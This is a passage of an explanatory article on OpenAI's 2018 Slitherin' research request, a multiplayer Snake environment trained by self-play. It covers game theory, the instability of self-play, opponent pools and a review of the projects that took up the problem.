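# Slitherin': OpenAI's 2018 request for a multiplayer Snake environment solved by self-play

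## What did the Slitherin' problem ask for?

Slitherin' is a problem in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The AI laboratory OpenAI published it on January 31, 2018, in a list titled "Requests for Research 2.0". OpenAI asked readers to build a multiplayer version of the video game Snake and train programs on it by self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves. Readers were then to check whether the programs had learned only to eat and avoid each other, or also to attack, set traps and gang up.

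The date comes from OpenAI's blog index. According to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a tally of links to the company on the forum Hacker News, someone posted the list there the same day and it got four points, compared with 646 for OpenAI's Dota 2 bots that June. The list was a sequel to OpenAI's first collection of open problems, which had led to several papers. OpenAI kept that collection in a public repository, which Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates to June 2016.

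OpenAI wrote the new list for newcomers who wanted a way into the field and practitioners who wanted practice, and mentioned that solving a problem was a good way to get a job there. Packt Hub reported at the time that OpenAI described the seven problems as unsolved questions from its own research. Each had a number of stars, evidently for difficulty. Slitherin' had two, the fewest; four others had three, one had four, and a program to prove Olympiad inequalities had five. "Unsolved" seems too strong for Slitherin', since OpenAI had published work on competitive self-play in October 2017. The method existed, but nobody had yet supplied a Snake environment to try it on and reported the results.

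OpenAI listed two warm-ups above the seven problems, gave each one star, and labelled them as already solved. One was to build ordinary single-player Snake, train an agent with any RL algorithm, and report whether it can win. Slitherin' adds more snakes and is rated one star higher, but the extra snakes change the problem more than that difference suggests.

### Snake, slither.io and Gym

Snake began as a two-player game. In the 1976 arcade game *Blockade*, each player steered a line that kept growing, and the player who went longer without crashing won. The single-player version came later (Brown, Pires de Araújo and Grichshenko, 2021, *Snakes AI Competition 2020 and 2021 Report*), and Nokia's phones made it famous. It limited the length of the trail and added apples, which each make the snake one unit longer. The player steers only the head, and the body follows along the same path. Hitting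 a wall or the snake's own body ends the game, so every apple raises the score but leaves less room to move.

OpenAI cited slither.io as inspiration, a browser and phone game that Steve Howse released in March 2016. Hundreds of players share one round arena. A snake dies when its head touches another snake's body, and its corpse breaks up into pellets that are worth more than ordinary food. Snakes can also burn some of their mass for a burst of speed. A snake can kill a rival only by putting its body where the rival's head is about to go. Players do this by cutting across a rival's path, or by coiling around a smaller snake and tightening the loop until it crashes, so "attack" and "trap" in OpenAI's question have fairly concrete meanings.

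OpenAI wanted the game as a Gym environment. Gym is the programming interface that OpenAI released in April 2016 to connect learning programs with simulated worlds. OpenAI's guide to Gym starts with two concepts, the environment and the agent. The environment is the world outside the learner, which here means the board, the fruit and the rules. The agent is the learner, and its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action. The program resets the environment and receives a first observation. The agent then repeatedly picks an action, and each time the environment returns a new observation, a numerical reward and a flag that shows whether the game is over. This shared format lets people run the same RL algorithm on different games.

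However, the loop handles only one agent. It takes one action and returns one observation and one reward, so anyone building multiplayer Snake has to adapt it. In *slitherin gym*, an environment that someone wrote in response to the request, the "action" is a list with one move for each snake, and the "observation" is a stack of grids, one for each snake.

OpenAI had already made slither.io available to RL agents through *Universe*, a platform released on December 5, 2016. Universe could turn any program into a Gym environment by running it behind a remote desktop, and its first release included slither.io. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements. OpenAI also trained its own slither.io agents. One agent typically controlled 32 copies of the game at once, at five frames per second, and reacted in about 150 milliseconds over the public internet,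 compared with about 250 milliseconds for a human.

OpenAI didn't say why it wanted a clone, but an obvious reason is that self-play calls for a simulator that waits for every agent's move, restarts on demand, and lets the experimenter choose which policy controls each snake. Universe worked without access to a game's internals, so it couldn't offer the experimenter that control. It provided a player in a live game that ran in real time, with lag, among whoever else happened to be playing.

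### The three parts of the request

OpenAI asked for a "reasonably large" field with several snakes. Fruit appears at random, and a snake that eats it grows. A snake dies when it collides with the wall, itself or another snake, and the game ends when all the snakes are dead. OpenAI advised builders to start with two snakes and scale up from there.

OpenAI next asked readers to train an agent by self-play, using any RL algorithm they liked. It warned that self-play is unstable, and compared this to the trouble people have with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes while another learns to spot them. It suggested training the current policy against a distribution of past policies, and asked which approach works best. This is the closest the request comes to a scientific question, because answering it requires comparing methods.

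The last part was to inspect the behaviour. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agent competently pursues food and avoids other snakes, and whether it learns to attack, trap or gang up on them. It asked for videos as evidence, posted on Twitter. The rules don't mention attacking, so any such behaviour would emerge only if the agents discovered that it helped them.

### Snake as a Markov game

The standard formal model for several agents in one environment is the Markov game. Chung, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Battlesnake Challenge*, wrote it out for Battlesnake, an online competition in a multiplayer version of Snake. Lightly rewritten for n snakes, the game is a tuple

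M = (N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ)

- N is the set of snakes, numbered 1 to n, with n greater than one.
- S is the set of states. A state in Snake records where each snake's body lies, in order from head to tail, and where the fruit is.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to snake i: up, down, left or right. All the snakes move at once, and their moves together form the joint action (a₁, …, aₙ). Two snakes have 16 joint actions and four snakes have 256.
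- T is the transition function. T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) is the probability that the game passes from state s to state s′ after that joint action. Most of a Snake move is mechanical, and the chance comes from where new fruit lands.
- Rᵢ is the reward function of snake i. It too depends on the state and on the whole joint action, since a snake can die because of where another one went.
- γ is the discount factor, a number that sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

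The warm-up problem has only one snake, which makes it a Markov decision process, the ordinary setting of RL. What happens next depends on the current position, the agent's move, and where the fruit randomly appears. The odds of each outcome stay the same throughout training, so what the agent learns about a position remains true.

A second snake takes this away. Suppose snake 2 follows the policy π₂, so that π₂(a₂ | s) is the probability that it makes move a₂ in state s. Snake 1 then faces these odds:

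P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over the four moves of snake 2. The rules of the game, T, never change. But π₂ sits inside the formula, and if snake 2 is learning, then π₂ changes, and with it the odds that snake 1 faces for the very same move in the very same position. RL researchers call such a world non-stationary.

Suppose snake 1 can reach a fruit by passing just in front of its rival, snake 2. Early in training, snake 2 blocks the way one time in ten, and snake 1 learns that the shortcut is worth the risk. Then snake 2 learns to cut snakes off and blocks it nine times in ten. Snake 1's estimate was correct when it learned it, but relying on it now usually gets it killed. Once snake 1 adapts, snake 2's estimates become outdated too. If snake 2 stopped learning, the formula would describe a fixed world again, and snake 1 would face something like the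 warm-up with a moving obstacle. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the learner, so every improvement to the learner also changes its world. OpenAI suggested using past opponents as a remedy, since they change more slowly.

### What OpenAI left open

The largest gap is the reward. OpenAI gave rules for growing, dying and ending the game, but no reward function Rᵢ, which an RL agent needs in order to learn. The obvious guess is one point per fruit and minus one for dying. Because the game runs until every snake is dead, every snake would then receive the penalty exactly once per finished game, even the best player. The penalty would distinguish good play from bad only through the discount factor, which makes a later death count less. Apart from that, a snake that dies loses only the fruit it would still have eaten.

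The last survivor gets no bonus either. In *Blockade* and Battlesnake, the goal is to outlive the others. Under OpenAI's rules, the last snake alive goes on playing single-player Snake until it crashes. The rules include neither hunger nor a time limit, so a cautious snake can circle in a corner forever. Battlesnake prevents this with a health counter that starts at 100, falls by one each turn and returns to 100 when the snake eats.

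OpenAI did not fully specify the collision rules. If two heads meet, the plain reading is that both snakes die. In Battlesnake the longer snake survives and snakes of equal length both die, while in the two-player game of *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) a head-on collision ends in a tie. These differences affect how boldly a snake can play, because a long snake can charge a shorter one under the Battlesnake rule but gains nothing by charging if both always die. OpenAI also left out the slither.io feature that most directly rewards killing, which is that dead snakes turn into food. Under a literal reading of the written rules, fruit appears only at random, so a kill provides no food.

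OpenAI also did not specify a board size, a number of fruits or an observation format. The observation format determines what an agent can learn. In *Implementing and solving a multiplayer snake game environment using self-play*, Francis (2019) gave each snake seven numbers as input and three possible actions. Seven numbers cannot describe the outline of a long rival, which a snake would presumably need to know to trap it. Chung and colleagues used a grid with three layers, for the food, the snake itself and all the others, with heads marked differently from bodies. This grid still omits part of the game state. If a six-cell snake fills a block of two rows by three columns with its head in the top left corner, its tail may be at the bottom left or the bottom right, and the grid is the same in both cases. A rival would need to know where the tail is to predict which cell is about to come free.

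Finally, OpenAI asked people to "solve" the environment but gave no test for whether they had. Single-player Snake has a natural end point, when the snake fills the board. In the multiplayer game, a score depends on the opponents, and a policy that beats its own earlier copies may still lose to an unfamiliar opponent. The questions about behaviour also lack a test. A video of one snake crashing into another looks much the same whether the survivor planned the crash or was only heading for a fruit.

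### Shared interests, and why ganging up takes three

A two-player game is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other's loss, as in chess. In the notation above, this means R₁ + R₂ = 0 after every move. OpenAI didn't specify a reward, so a builder could make Slitherin' zero-sum, for instance by setting each snake's reward to its own fruit count minus its rival's. But the rules as written have fruit, deaths and no winner, and they lead most naturally to a general-sum game, in which the total reward can vary. With one point per fruit, two careful snakes might eat 20 each before they die, for a total of 40, while two reckless ones might collide on the fifth turn before eating any. Both snakes do better in the careful game, so unlike chess players, they share an interest in staying apart.

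Last-survivor rewards, by contrast, make killing the rival in a two-snake game the same as winning. Chung and colleagues gave 1 to the last snake alive and −1 to each snake that died, and with two snakes these cancel. (They also gave each snake 0.002 for every turn it survived, so even this game is only nearly zero-sum.) In OpenAI's version, killing a rival is at most a means to more fruit, and whether it helps depends on numbers that OpenAI didn't specify. If the board holds one fruit at a time, two equal snakes get about half the fruit each, and a snake that kills the other gets all the fruit that appears afterward. On a large field full of fruit, a snake can eat only as fast as it can travel, so killing a rival gains it little more than space, and attacking risks a crash. An agent that never attacks under those conditions may still have learned the game well.

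Ganging up requires at least three snakes, so that two can cooperate against a third. ColosseumRL, a platform from the University of California, Irvine, includes a four-player Snake variant called Tron. Its developers note that free-for-alls like this, unlike two-player games, have no clear optimal strategy, because an agent's success depends on who else is playing. They add that agents that implicitly team up might have an advantage. In Slitherin', such a team would have to form without communication, between snakes that each collect their own reward. If two snakes box in a third, both gain from its death, but the one that closes the trap takes most of the risk, so each would do better to leave that job to the other.

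OpenAI sensibly advised starting with two snakes. With only two, researchers can still look for attacks and traps, but they can't study ganging up. kcobbe's *slitherin*, an environment written in response to the request, supports at most two snakes.

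## Why is self-play unstable, and does training against past policies help?

In self-play the opponent changes whenever the learner does, and OpenAI warned that this makes training unstable. Rock-paper-scissors is about the simplest game with this problem. Suppose each new version of the learner trains until it plays as well as possible against the previous one. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 will always play paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game, so a graph of win rates against the previous version would look perfect even though version 301 plays exactly as version 1 did.

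Self-play in Snake can cycle for the same reason, even if both players see the whole board. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) counts any game with simultaneous moves as one of imperfect information, since neither player knows what the other is about to do. Suppose snake 1 can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and snake 2 wants to block it. Snake 2 has to guess, and if either snake has a fixed habit, the other can learn to exploit it. Styles of play might cycle too. An aggressive snake might beat a greedy one by cutting it off, a cautious snake might outlast the aggressive one, and the greedy snake might beat the cautious one by eating more.

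### Fictitious play

The classic remedy is fictitious play, which the mathematician George W. Brown introduced in 1951. The learner picks its best response to the average of all past play, instead of to the latest version alone. If the record contains r rocks, p papers and s scissors, playing rock once against each would score s − p in total, paper would score r − s, and scissors would score p − r. The learner picks the move with the highest total. This example assumes that when two moves tie, the learner switches to the one it didn't just play.

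| Round | Move | Record (r, p, s) | Rock, paper and scissors would earn | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | paper |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | paper |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | scissors (tie) |
| 4 | scissors | 1, 2, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | scissors |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0, −1, 1 | scissors |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1, −2, 1 | rock (tie) |
| 7 | rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1, −1, 0 | rock |

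From round 4 on, each move comes three times in a row. After 15 rounds the three moves have been played 4, 5 and 6 times, and after 150 rounds 49, 50 and 51 times, which is nearly one third each. If a player drew its moves at random from the 150-round record, even an opponent who knew the record could gain only 1/150 of a point per game. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies.

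But only the average settles down, while the learner's current move keeps cycling and is as predictable in round 151 as ever. Rudolph and colleagues explain that to play the average, an agent has to draw one of its past policies at random at the start of each game and stick with it to the end. Someone who trains a snake this way and keeps only the newest version loses the policies needed to play the average. Fictitious play also takes a lot of compute, because in a large game each round requires solving an entire RL problem.

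### The comparison with GANs

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), to which OpenAI compared self-play, can also cycle. Suppose the generator, the network that makes fake images, fools the detector with pictures of cats. The detector learns to reject them, so the generator switches to dogs. Once the detector has learned to reject fake dogs and no longer rejects fake cats, the generator can switch back to cats.

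Ma, Letcher and colleagues (2021), in *Polymatrix Competitive Gradient Descent*, treat GANs and multi-agent RL as the same kind of mathematical problem. Several learners each try to reduce their own loss, which depends on everybody's parameters. The usual method is simultaneous gradient descent: each learner takes a small step in the direction that reduces its own loss fastest, as if the others were standing still. This can fail even in tiny games. Let one player control the number x and try to make the product xy small, while the other controls y and tries to make it large. The balance point is x = y = 0. With step size η, the updates are

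x ← x − ηy  and  y ← y + ηx

and a line of algebra shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the balance point by 1 + η². If the players start at distance 1 and use η = 0.1, then after 100 steps they have gone round the balance point about one and a half times and are at distance 1.64. Smaller steps only slow the drift.

Progress is harder to measure in self-play than in GAN training, where people can check the generated pictures against a fixed collection of real ones. An agent in self-play has only its copies to compare itself with, and it wins about half its games against an equal copy whether the two are improving or cycling through the same strategies.

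### How an opponent pool works

An opponent pool is a cheap approximation to fictitious play. It works like this:

1. Save a copy of the starting policy in the pool.
2. Draw an opponent from the pool at random and freeze it, so that it plays but does not learn.
3. Play games against it, and update the learner with an ordinary RL algorithm.
4. After a set number of updates, or once the learner wins often enough, add a snapshot of it to the pool.
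5. If the pool is full, delete the oldest snapshot. Then go back to step 2.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the choice of opponents as an outer loop around ordinary training. In plain self-play, the opponent pool contains only the current policy, so the outer loop does nothing. If the pool keeps every snapshot, and the learner trains to a full best response before each new one, the procedure becomes fictitious play. Most pools are somewhere in between. The learner improves only a little before each snapshot instead of reaching a best response, and people usually keep the final policy rather than the average policy.

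Deleting old snapshots saves memory and avoids wasting games on weak opponents, but it can bring the cycle back. A rock-paper-scissors learner that always plays the best response to its last two versions will play paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, and then paper again. This cycle is twice as long as the original, but the learner still makes no progress. Real policies change more gradually, so the example illustrates a risk of small pools but doesn't predict how training will go.

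### OpenAI's simulated wrestlers

OpenAI's suggestion of "a distribution of past policies" came from its own recent work. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, October 2017) describes four two-player contests in a simulated 3D world. They were a race to goals on opposite sides, a game in which one agent tries to block the other's way, sumo wrestling, and a penalty shootout. The agents had either a humanoid body or a four-legged "ant" body. A win was generally worth 1,000 points and a loss −1,000, and in sumo both agents lost 1,000 for a draw.

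Bansal and colleagues trained the agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how far each update can change the policy. At first the agents also got small rewards for basics such as standing up, since an agent that can't stand will never win by accident. These rewards shrank to zero over the first 10–15% of a typical run.

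When agents trained against the latest version of their opponent, one often got ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against old versions drawn at random worked much better. To find out how old the opponents should be, Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents by self-play with four rules for choosing opponents, then had the agents wrestle each other. They averaged the results over many points in training, with 800 games for each win rate.

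| Opponents during training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth of history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both bodies, but the best rule for choosing opponents differed. For the humanoid, using the whole history was hardly better than using only the latest version. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over at once, so its opponent learns nothing, whereas an untrained ant in a small ring is still an obstacle. An untrained snake is probably more like the humanoid, since it soon runs into something and dies, so I expect recent opponents to work best for Snake.

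The evidence is decent but not conclusive. The test seems to have used one training run per rule and body, so luck may explain some of the differences. The agents also faced only each other.

Even when agents trained against past opponents, very long training made them good against their particular opponent but poor against agents from other runs, and their win rates oscillated. Bansal and colleagues then trained three policies together, each playing against current and past versions of all three. This clearly helped the humanoid but hardly helped the ant, perhaps because separate runs produced similar ant policies.

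### Changing the optimiser instead of the opponents

Ma and colleagues tried another remedy, and one of their tests was a four-player game of Snake. Their method, polymatrix competitive gradient descent, lets each player take into account the steps that the others are about to take. The update is

θ ← θ − η(I + ηH)⁻¹ξ

where θ contains the parameters of all the players, ξ contains the gradient of each player's own loss, I is the identity matrix, and H records how each player's gradient shifts when another player's parameters change. If the players don't affect each other, H is zero and this is ordinary gradient descent. In the xy game, it gives the old step divided by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the players' distance from the balance point then shrinks from 1 to 0.61 in 100 steps instead of growing to 1.64.

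The Snake board measured 20 by 20, and each snake started five cells long. A snake got 1 point for a fruit, lost 1 for a collision, got 1 for being the last alive, and got 20 for a "capture", when a rival crashed into its body. Ma and colleagues trained four snakes together with their method for 15,000 rounds of 32 games, and did the same with simultaneous gradient descent and two earlier methods for damping the cycles. Then they mixed the snakes, taking one, two or three trained with their own method and the rest from one of the other methods.

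Snakes trained with the new method won more than twice as often as the others, even when one of them faced three snakes from another method. This is good evidence that the learning rule matters in Snake. But the winner was the snake with the highest total reward, and one capture could earn as much as 20 fruit, so the win rate measures captures more than eating or survival. Trapping wouldn't count as a surprise discovery here either, because the snakes were directly rewarded for it. Ma and colleagues compared their method only with other optimisers, not with an opponent pool, so their experiment doesn't show which of the two remedies works better.

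### Do strong agents still need a pool?

For two-player zero-sum games, the case for pools has weakened a good deal since 2018. Rudolph and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with more than 7,000 training runs of seven algorithms on five games. The games were a version of liar's dice and four variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They measured exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent would win on average:

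expl(π₁, π₂) = ½ [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)]

Here J is player 1's expected total reward. The maximum is over all policies π₁′ for player 1 against π₂, and the minimum is over all policies π₂′ for player 2 against π₁. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always play rock have an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and two who play each move a third of the time have an exploitability of 0.

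Three policy-gradient methods, including PPO, did best. Neural fictitious self-play, which uses neural networks to approximate fictitious play, matched or nearly matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. The policy-gradient methods were ordinary except that they had a stronger entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably, than is usual in single-agent RL. Policy-gradient self-play can still cycle, but the bonus works against this. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it pulls the players toward choosing each move one third of the time.

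Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their study: four of the five games are much alike, each run lasted 10 million steps, and they tested only the original version of neural fictitious self-play, although many variants exist. I would add that none of the seven algorithms was PPO with a simple pool of random past opponents, which OpenAI had suggested.

Theory and results from other games support this. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play can approach an equilibrium of a slightly modified game of this type. "Best-iterate" means that some policy during training gets close, though not necessarily the last one. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues,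 2022) changed the learning dynamics so that training converged instead of cycling, and its agent reached the level of human experts in the board game Stratego. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) started with large updates and strong regularisation, which pulls the policy toward unpredictable play, and reduced both together during training. Its agent, which cost a few thousand dollars to train and used search during play, beat the most decorated Stratego player in history by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

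Generals.io is probably the most useful case for Slitherin'. In this online game, players move armies around a grid, mostly hidden from each other, and try to capture the opponent's base. Snake also has a grid and simultaneous moves, and the same developer built one Generals.io agent with a pool and another without.

The first agent learned to imitate strong humans and then improved by self-play. Straka (2026) recalls in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that plain self-play always led to extreme aggression, which good defenders could beat. He added an extra reward for gaining land, armies and castles, and had the agent play against a pool of three past agents, which he calls "a poor man's fictitious play". When the learner won more than 60% of its games against the pool, a new snapshot replaced the oldest agent. (Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial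 Generals Intelligence*, give the threshold as 45%, or about 55% when both sides always chose their most likely move.) The agent reached the top 25 on the one-on-one ladder.

The agent trained with the pool won 70.2% of 2,000 games against the agent with only the extra reward, but both won 73.6% of their games against the original imitation of human play. The pool stage also added training, which may explain part of the gain. Straka thinks the extra reward probably produced most of the climb up the ladder.

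For the second agent, Straka and colleagues dropped the pool, the human games and the extra reward. The agent always played against its current self, with an entropy bonus, and got 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. The version they entered still drew on past policies, because it used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. They suspect that this average retains skills against opponents that the newest version no longer meets. Near the end of training, the averaged version was still 32 Elo points stronger than the newest one.

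So a pool isn't necessary for superhuman play. It's less clear whether one would have helped, because Straka and colleagues changed nearly everything else too and didn't run the second agent with a pool. The second agent trained on 260 billion timesteps, roughly 1,800 times the first agent's total of about 143 million samples. A hobbyist with one computer and a slow Snake simulator would collect an amount of data much closer to the first agent's. For two snakes with a zero-sum reward, I'd start with well-tuned PPO and a generous entropy bonus, and add a pool if the snakes get stuck in one style.

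### Why many snakes may be different

These results depend on a property of two-player zero-sum games. A player with zero exploitability can't lose on average to anyone, as long as it plays each side half the time. So it makes sense to look for one unexploitable policy, and any method that finds one will do. The guarantee doesn't hold with general-sum rewards or more than two players.

Suppose two snakes approach the same fruit and each can go for it or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. If both go, they crash and get −1 each, and if both yield, they get 0. It is an equilibrium for snake 1 to go and snake 2 to yield, because neither gains by changing its move alone, and the reverse is also an equilibrium. If the snake that goes in one training run is paired with the snake that goes in another, they crash, even though each played well with its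 original partner. If instead one policy controls both snakes and can't tell them apart, the only equilibrium is for each to go half the time. They then crash in a quarter of their encounters and average 0 points, whereas taking turns would give them an average of half a point each.

Playing against the average of past strategies can also fail to converge. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get 0 for a tie. Both players want to avoid ties, so the game is no longer zero-sum. From some starting points, fictitious play cycles forever and the average strategies never converge. An opponent pool for Slitherin' therefore has no general guarantee of convergence, even if it keeps every snapshot.

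A third snake adds the problem of alliances. A policy that is safe against any one rival may still lose to two that close in from both sides. The evidence on this is limited. Rudolph and colleagues tested only two-player zero-sum games. Sokota and colleagues also covered cooperative games and a three-player card game, but the rules of those games fix who is on whose side. The Generals.io simulator supports free-for-all games, but Straka and colleagues left learning in them to future work.

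Ma and colleagues trained four snakes that each played for themselves, and they proved that their method converges in general-sum games with any number of players, provided training starts close enough to a suitable equilibrium. Their update accounts only for effects between pairs of players, and they warn that this may not be enough when larger groups interact strongly. Two snakes trapping a third is a plausible example, since neither may be dangerous alone.

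## What did people who took up the problem build and find?

At least eight projects took up Slitherin', but most went no further than building an environment or working on single-player Snake. Only Karl Cobbe and Lawrence Francis reported how several trained snakes behaved toward each other, Cobbe in a few lines on a code-sharing site and Francis on a poster.

### Cobbe's two snakes

Cobbe published code, videos and a short summary under the username kcobbe. A single snake came close to optimal play after about 5,000 policy updates, which took an hour on a machine with 28 processors and a good graphics card. With two snakes, scores levelled off after about 50,000 updates and ten hours, and play was still suboptimal. Each update took about 0.7 seconds in both cases, so the longer training time came from the extra updates.

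While the two snakes trained, the program regularly saved copies of the policy to use as opponents. Cobbe measured progress by the learner's scores against a random sample of these copies, and noted that performance is harder to quantify with two snakes than with one. A flat score could mean that the learner has stopped improving, but it could also mean that the learner is improving while the sample gets stronger as newer copies enter it.

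According to Cobbe, the snakes developed some reasonable ways of attacking and defending but still often made avoidable mistakes. Cobbe didn't define or count attacks. The board was fairly small, to make training faster, whereas OpenAI had asked for a reasonably large one. Snakes on a small board constantly get in each other's way, so some apparent attacks may just be the result of crowding.

### Francis's four snakes

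Francis used a much larger grid, 40 by 40 cells, and trained two snakes and then four. A new fruit appeared whenever a snake ate one, and dead snakes turned into fruit, as in slither.io. A snake gained 30 points for eating a fruit and lost 100 for dying. Francis considered the game solved at an overall score of 500 with two snakes and 1,000 with four. If the overall score is the sum of all the snakes' points, including one death each, both scores correspond to about 12 fruit per snake.

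Each snake received seven numbers. Three showed whether there was an obstacle directly ahead, to the left or to the right, two gave the position of the nearest fruit, and two gave the position of the nearest rival's head. Francis rotated these positions so that each snake always seemed to be heading north, which left three possible moves: left, right and straight on. A network with one hidden layer of four neurons chose the move. With the usual bias terms, such a network has only 47 adjustable numbers.

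Francis trained it with PPO but left out the second network that normally estimates how good a position is, and instead credited each move with all the reward that came after it. This method is simpler but noisier, because a good move shortly before an unrelated crash also gets blamed for the crash.

The snakes behaved differently in each experiment:

- Two snakes trained with an "exploration curriculum" both went for the nearest fruit and avoided the walls and each other. (Bansal and colleagues used this term for their temporary early rewards, and Francis presumably meant the same.)
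- Without the curriculum, one snake chased and ate fruit. The other ran toward fruit but didn't eat it. Francis thought it was probably afraid of its rival and was waiting to take it out.
- With four snakes, two chased fruit. The other two each curled around a fruit, which kept rivals from eating it, and rivals that tried crashed into them and died.

These lasting differences in role cast doubt on whether the snakes were copies of a single policy, since copies should all have the same habits. The differences look more like a result of independent learning, in which each snake trains its own policy and treats the others as part of the environment. Separate policies can easily settle into different roles, such as one snake that always goes for a contested fruit and one that always yields.

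However, Francis called the method self-play and described a single policy network. One policy could produce both roles in the four-snake game. To circle a fruit forever, a snake only needs to go straight until the fruit is diagonally behind it on the right, and then turn right. In this loop, it keeps receiving the same few inputs, so it keeps circling. Another snake with the same policy but a different starting position might head straight for its fruit and eat it. This explanation works less well for the two-snake game, where one snake regularly ate and the other didn't. Overall, independent learning seems more likely. Francis also didn't mention past opponents, so we can learn little from the poster about how to make self-play stable.

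### What the other projects added

Jeewoo Kim, a first-year student at Imperial College London, used self-play for multiplayer Snake at Deep Learning Camp Jeju, a one-month research camp. This was the summer before Francis wrote that nobody had done it. *Competitive Self-Play in Multi-Snakes Environment* (Kim, 2018) describes training one snake against randomly chosen old versions of itself, as OpenAI had suggested.

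Kim's write-up describes a practical problem in self-play. The same network had to play every snake, and it took a picture of the board as input. If the picture always showed snake 1 in green and snake 2 in blue, a network that had learned to steer the green snake would play badly as the blue one. Kim therefore drew a separate picture for each snake, with that snake in green, its rivals in blue and the fruit in red.

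Kim first trained a single snake on a 10 by 10 board. After 10 million iterations of ordinary PPO, it reached the highest possible score. A version with self-play also learned well, but its scores fluctuated widely, which Kim attributed to the random choice of old opponents. On a 19 by 19 board, ordinary PPO learned nothing, because an untrained snake moves at random and, with one fruit among 361 cells, almost never earned a reward to learn from. Kim also reported running an experiment with three snakes on the small board, the one most relevant to Slitherin', but left the results and conclusions blank.

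The failure on Kim's larger board helps explain the other designs. Cobbe kept the board small. Francis used a board more than four times the size of Kim's larger one, but always gave each snake the location of the nearest fruit, so it had much less to discover.

Kim posted the code separately, under the username jdubkim (2018), as *Competitive Self-play on Multi Snakes Game Environment*. The code adds an action that cuts another snake's body. Kim's idea was that snakes that had outgrown the board could shorten each other, and so live longer and score more. Being attacked this way might therefore help a snake on a crowded board.

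Two other projects offered environments but reported no trained snakes. The multiplayer version of *gym-snake* puts three snakes and two fruit on a 25 by 25 board by default. The bodies are all the same colour and the heads differ only slightly in shade, so anyone who wants one policy to play every snake still has to solve Kim's problem. *Slither-in Inspired Snake Environment for OpenAI Gym* (slitherin-gym) solves it by giving each snake its own grid, with 1 for its own cells, 2 for other snakes and 3 for fruit. But heads and bodies get the same number, so a single grid doesn't show which end of a snake is its head.

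The contributors to thomasjhuang's *multisnakeRL* got two simple learning methods and several hand-written players working. Their to-do list still included deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each move. They also hadn't converted the game to Gym, which OpenAI had asked for.

They borrowed some of their code from an earlier project. In 2016, more than a year before OpenAI's request, Felix Crevier, Sebastien Dubois and Sebastien Levy wrote a multiplayer game inspired by slither.io for a Stanford course. Their code, which sds-dubois published as *snake.ai*, includes several learning methods and players that search ahead through possible moves. The three recommended starting training against hand-written opponents, because search-based ones are slow.

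Crevier and colleagues' program can also play 500 games between any chosen set of players and report the results, a feature the later projects lacked. With 500 games, a measured win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, small enough to detect a sizable difference between two training methods. Fixed opponents would also have helped with Cobbe's levelling-off problem, since they don't get stronger during training.

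Inspired by OpenAI's list, nicomon24, in *Sneks [Part 1]* (May 2019), announced a series about unstable learning among several agents, the central difficulty of Slitherin'. The first part covers only a single snake, trained with deep Q-learning for 10 million steps on a board with 14 by 14 usable cells. The snake learned to eat but struggled as it got longer. The multiplayer part apparently never appeared. The description of the code, nicomon24's *Sneks openAI gym environment*, still has the multiplayer environments on its to-do list, including one in which snakes could eat each other.

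Greg Surma's *Slitherin*, started in August 2018, stopped at the same point, with the multiplayer version still "currently being developed" at its last update in July 2021. Surma did finish a collection of ways to play single-player Snake on a 12 by 12 board. The best one, which involves no learning, finds a long path from the snake's head to its tail, usually covering the whole board, and follows it to a perfect score. A population of small neural networks that Surma improved by simulated evolution averaged about 22. Rival snakes would disrupt the path-following method because they could block the path at any time.

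### How the reward affects aggression

Each builder had to choose a reward, and the choice affects how much risk a snake should take. Suppose a snake can go for a contested fruit, with probability p of crashing and dying before it eats. Suppose also that it gets nothing if it stays away, and ignore any later rewards. With Francis's numbers, going for the fruit pays if

30(1 − p) − 100p > 0

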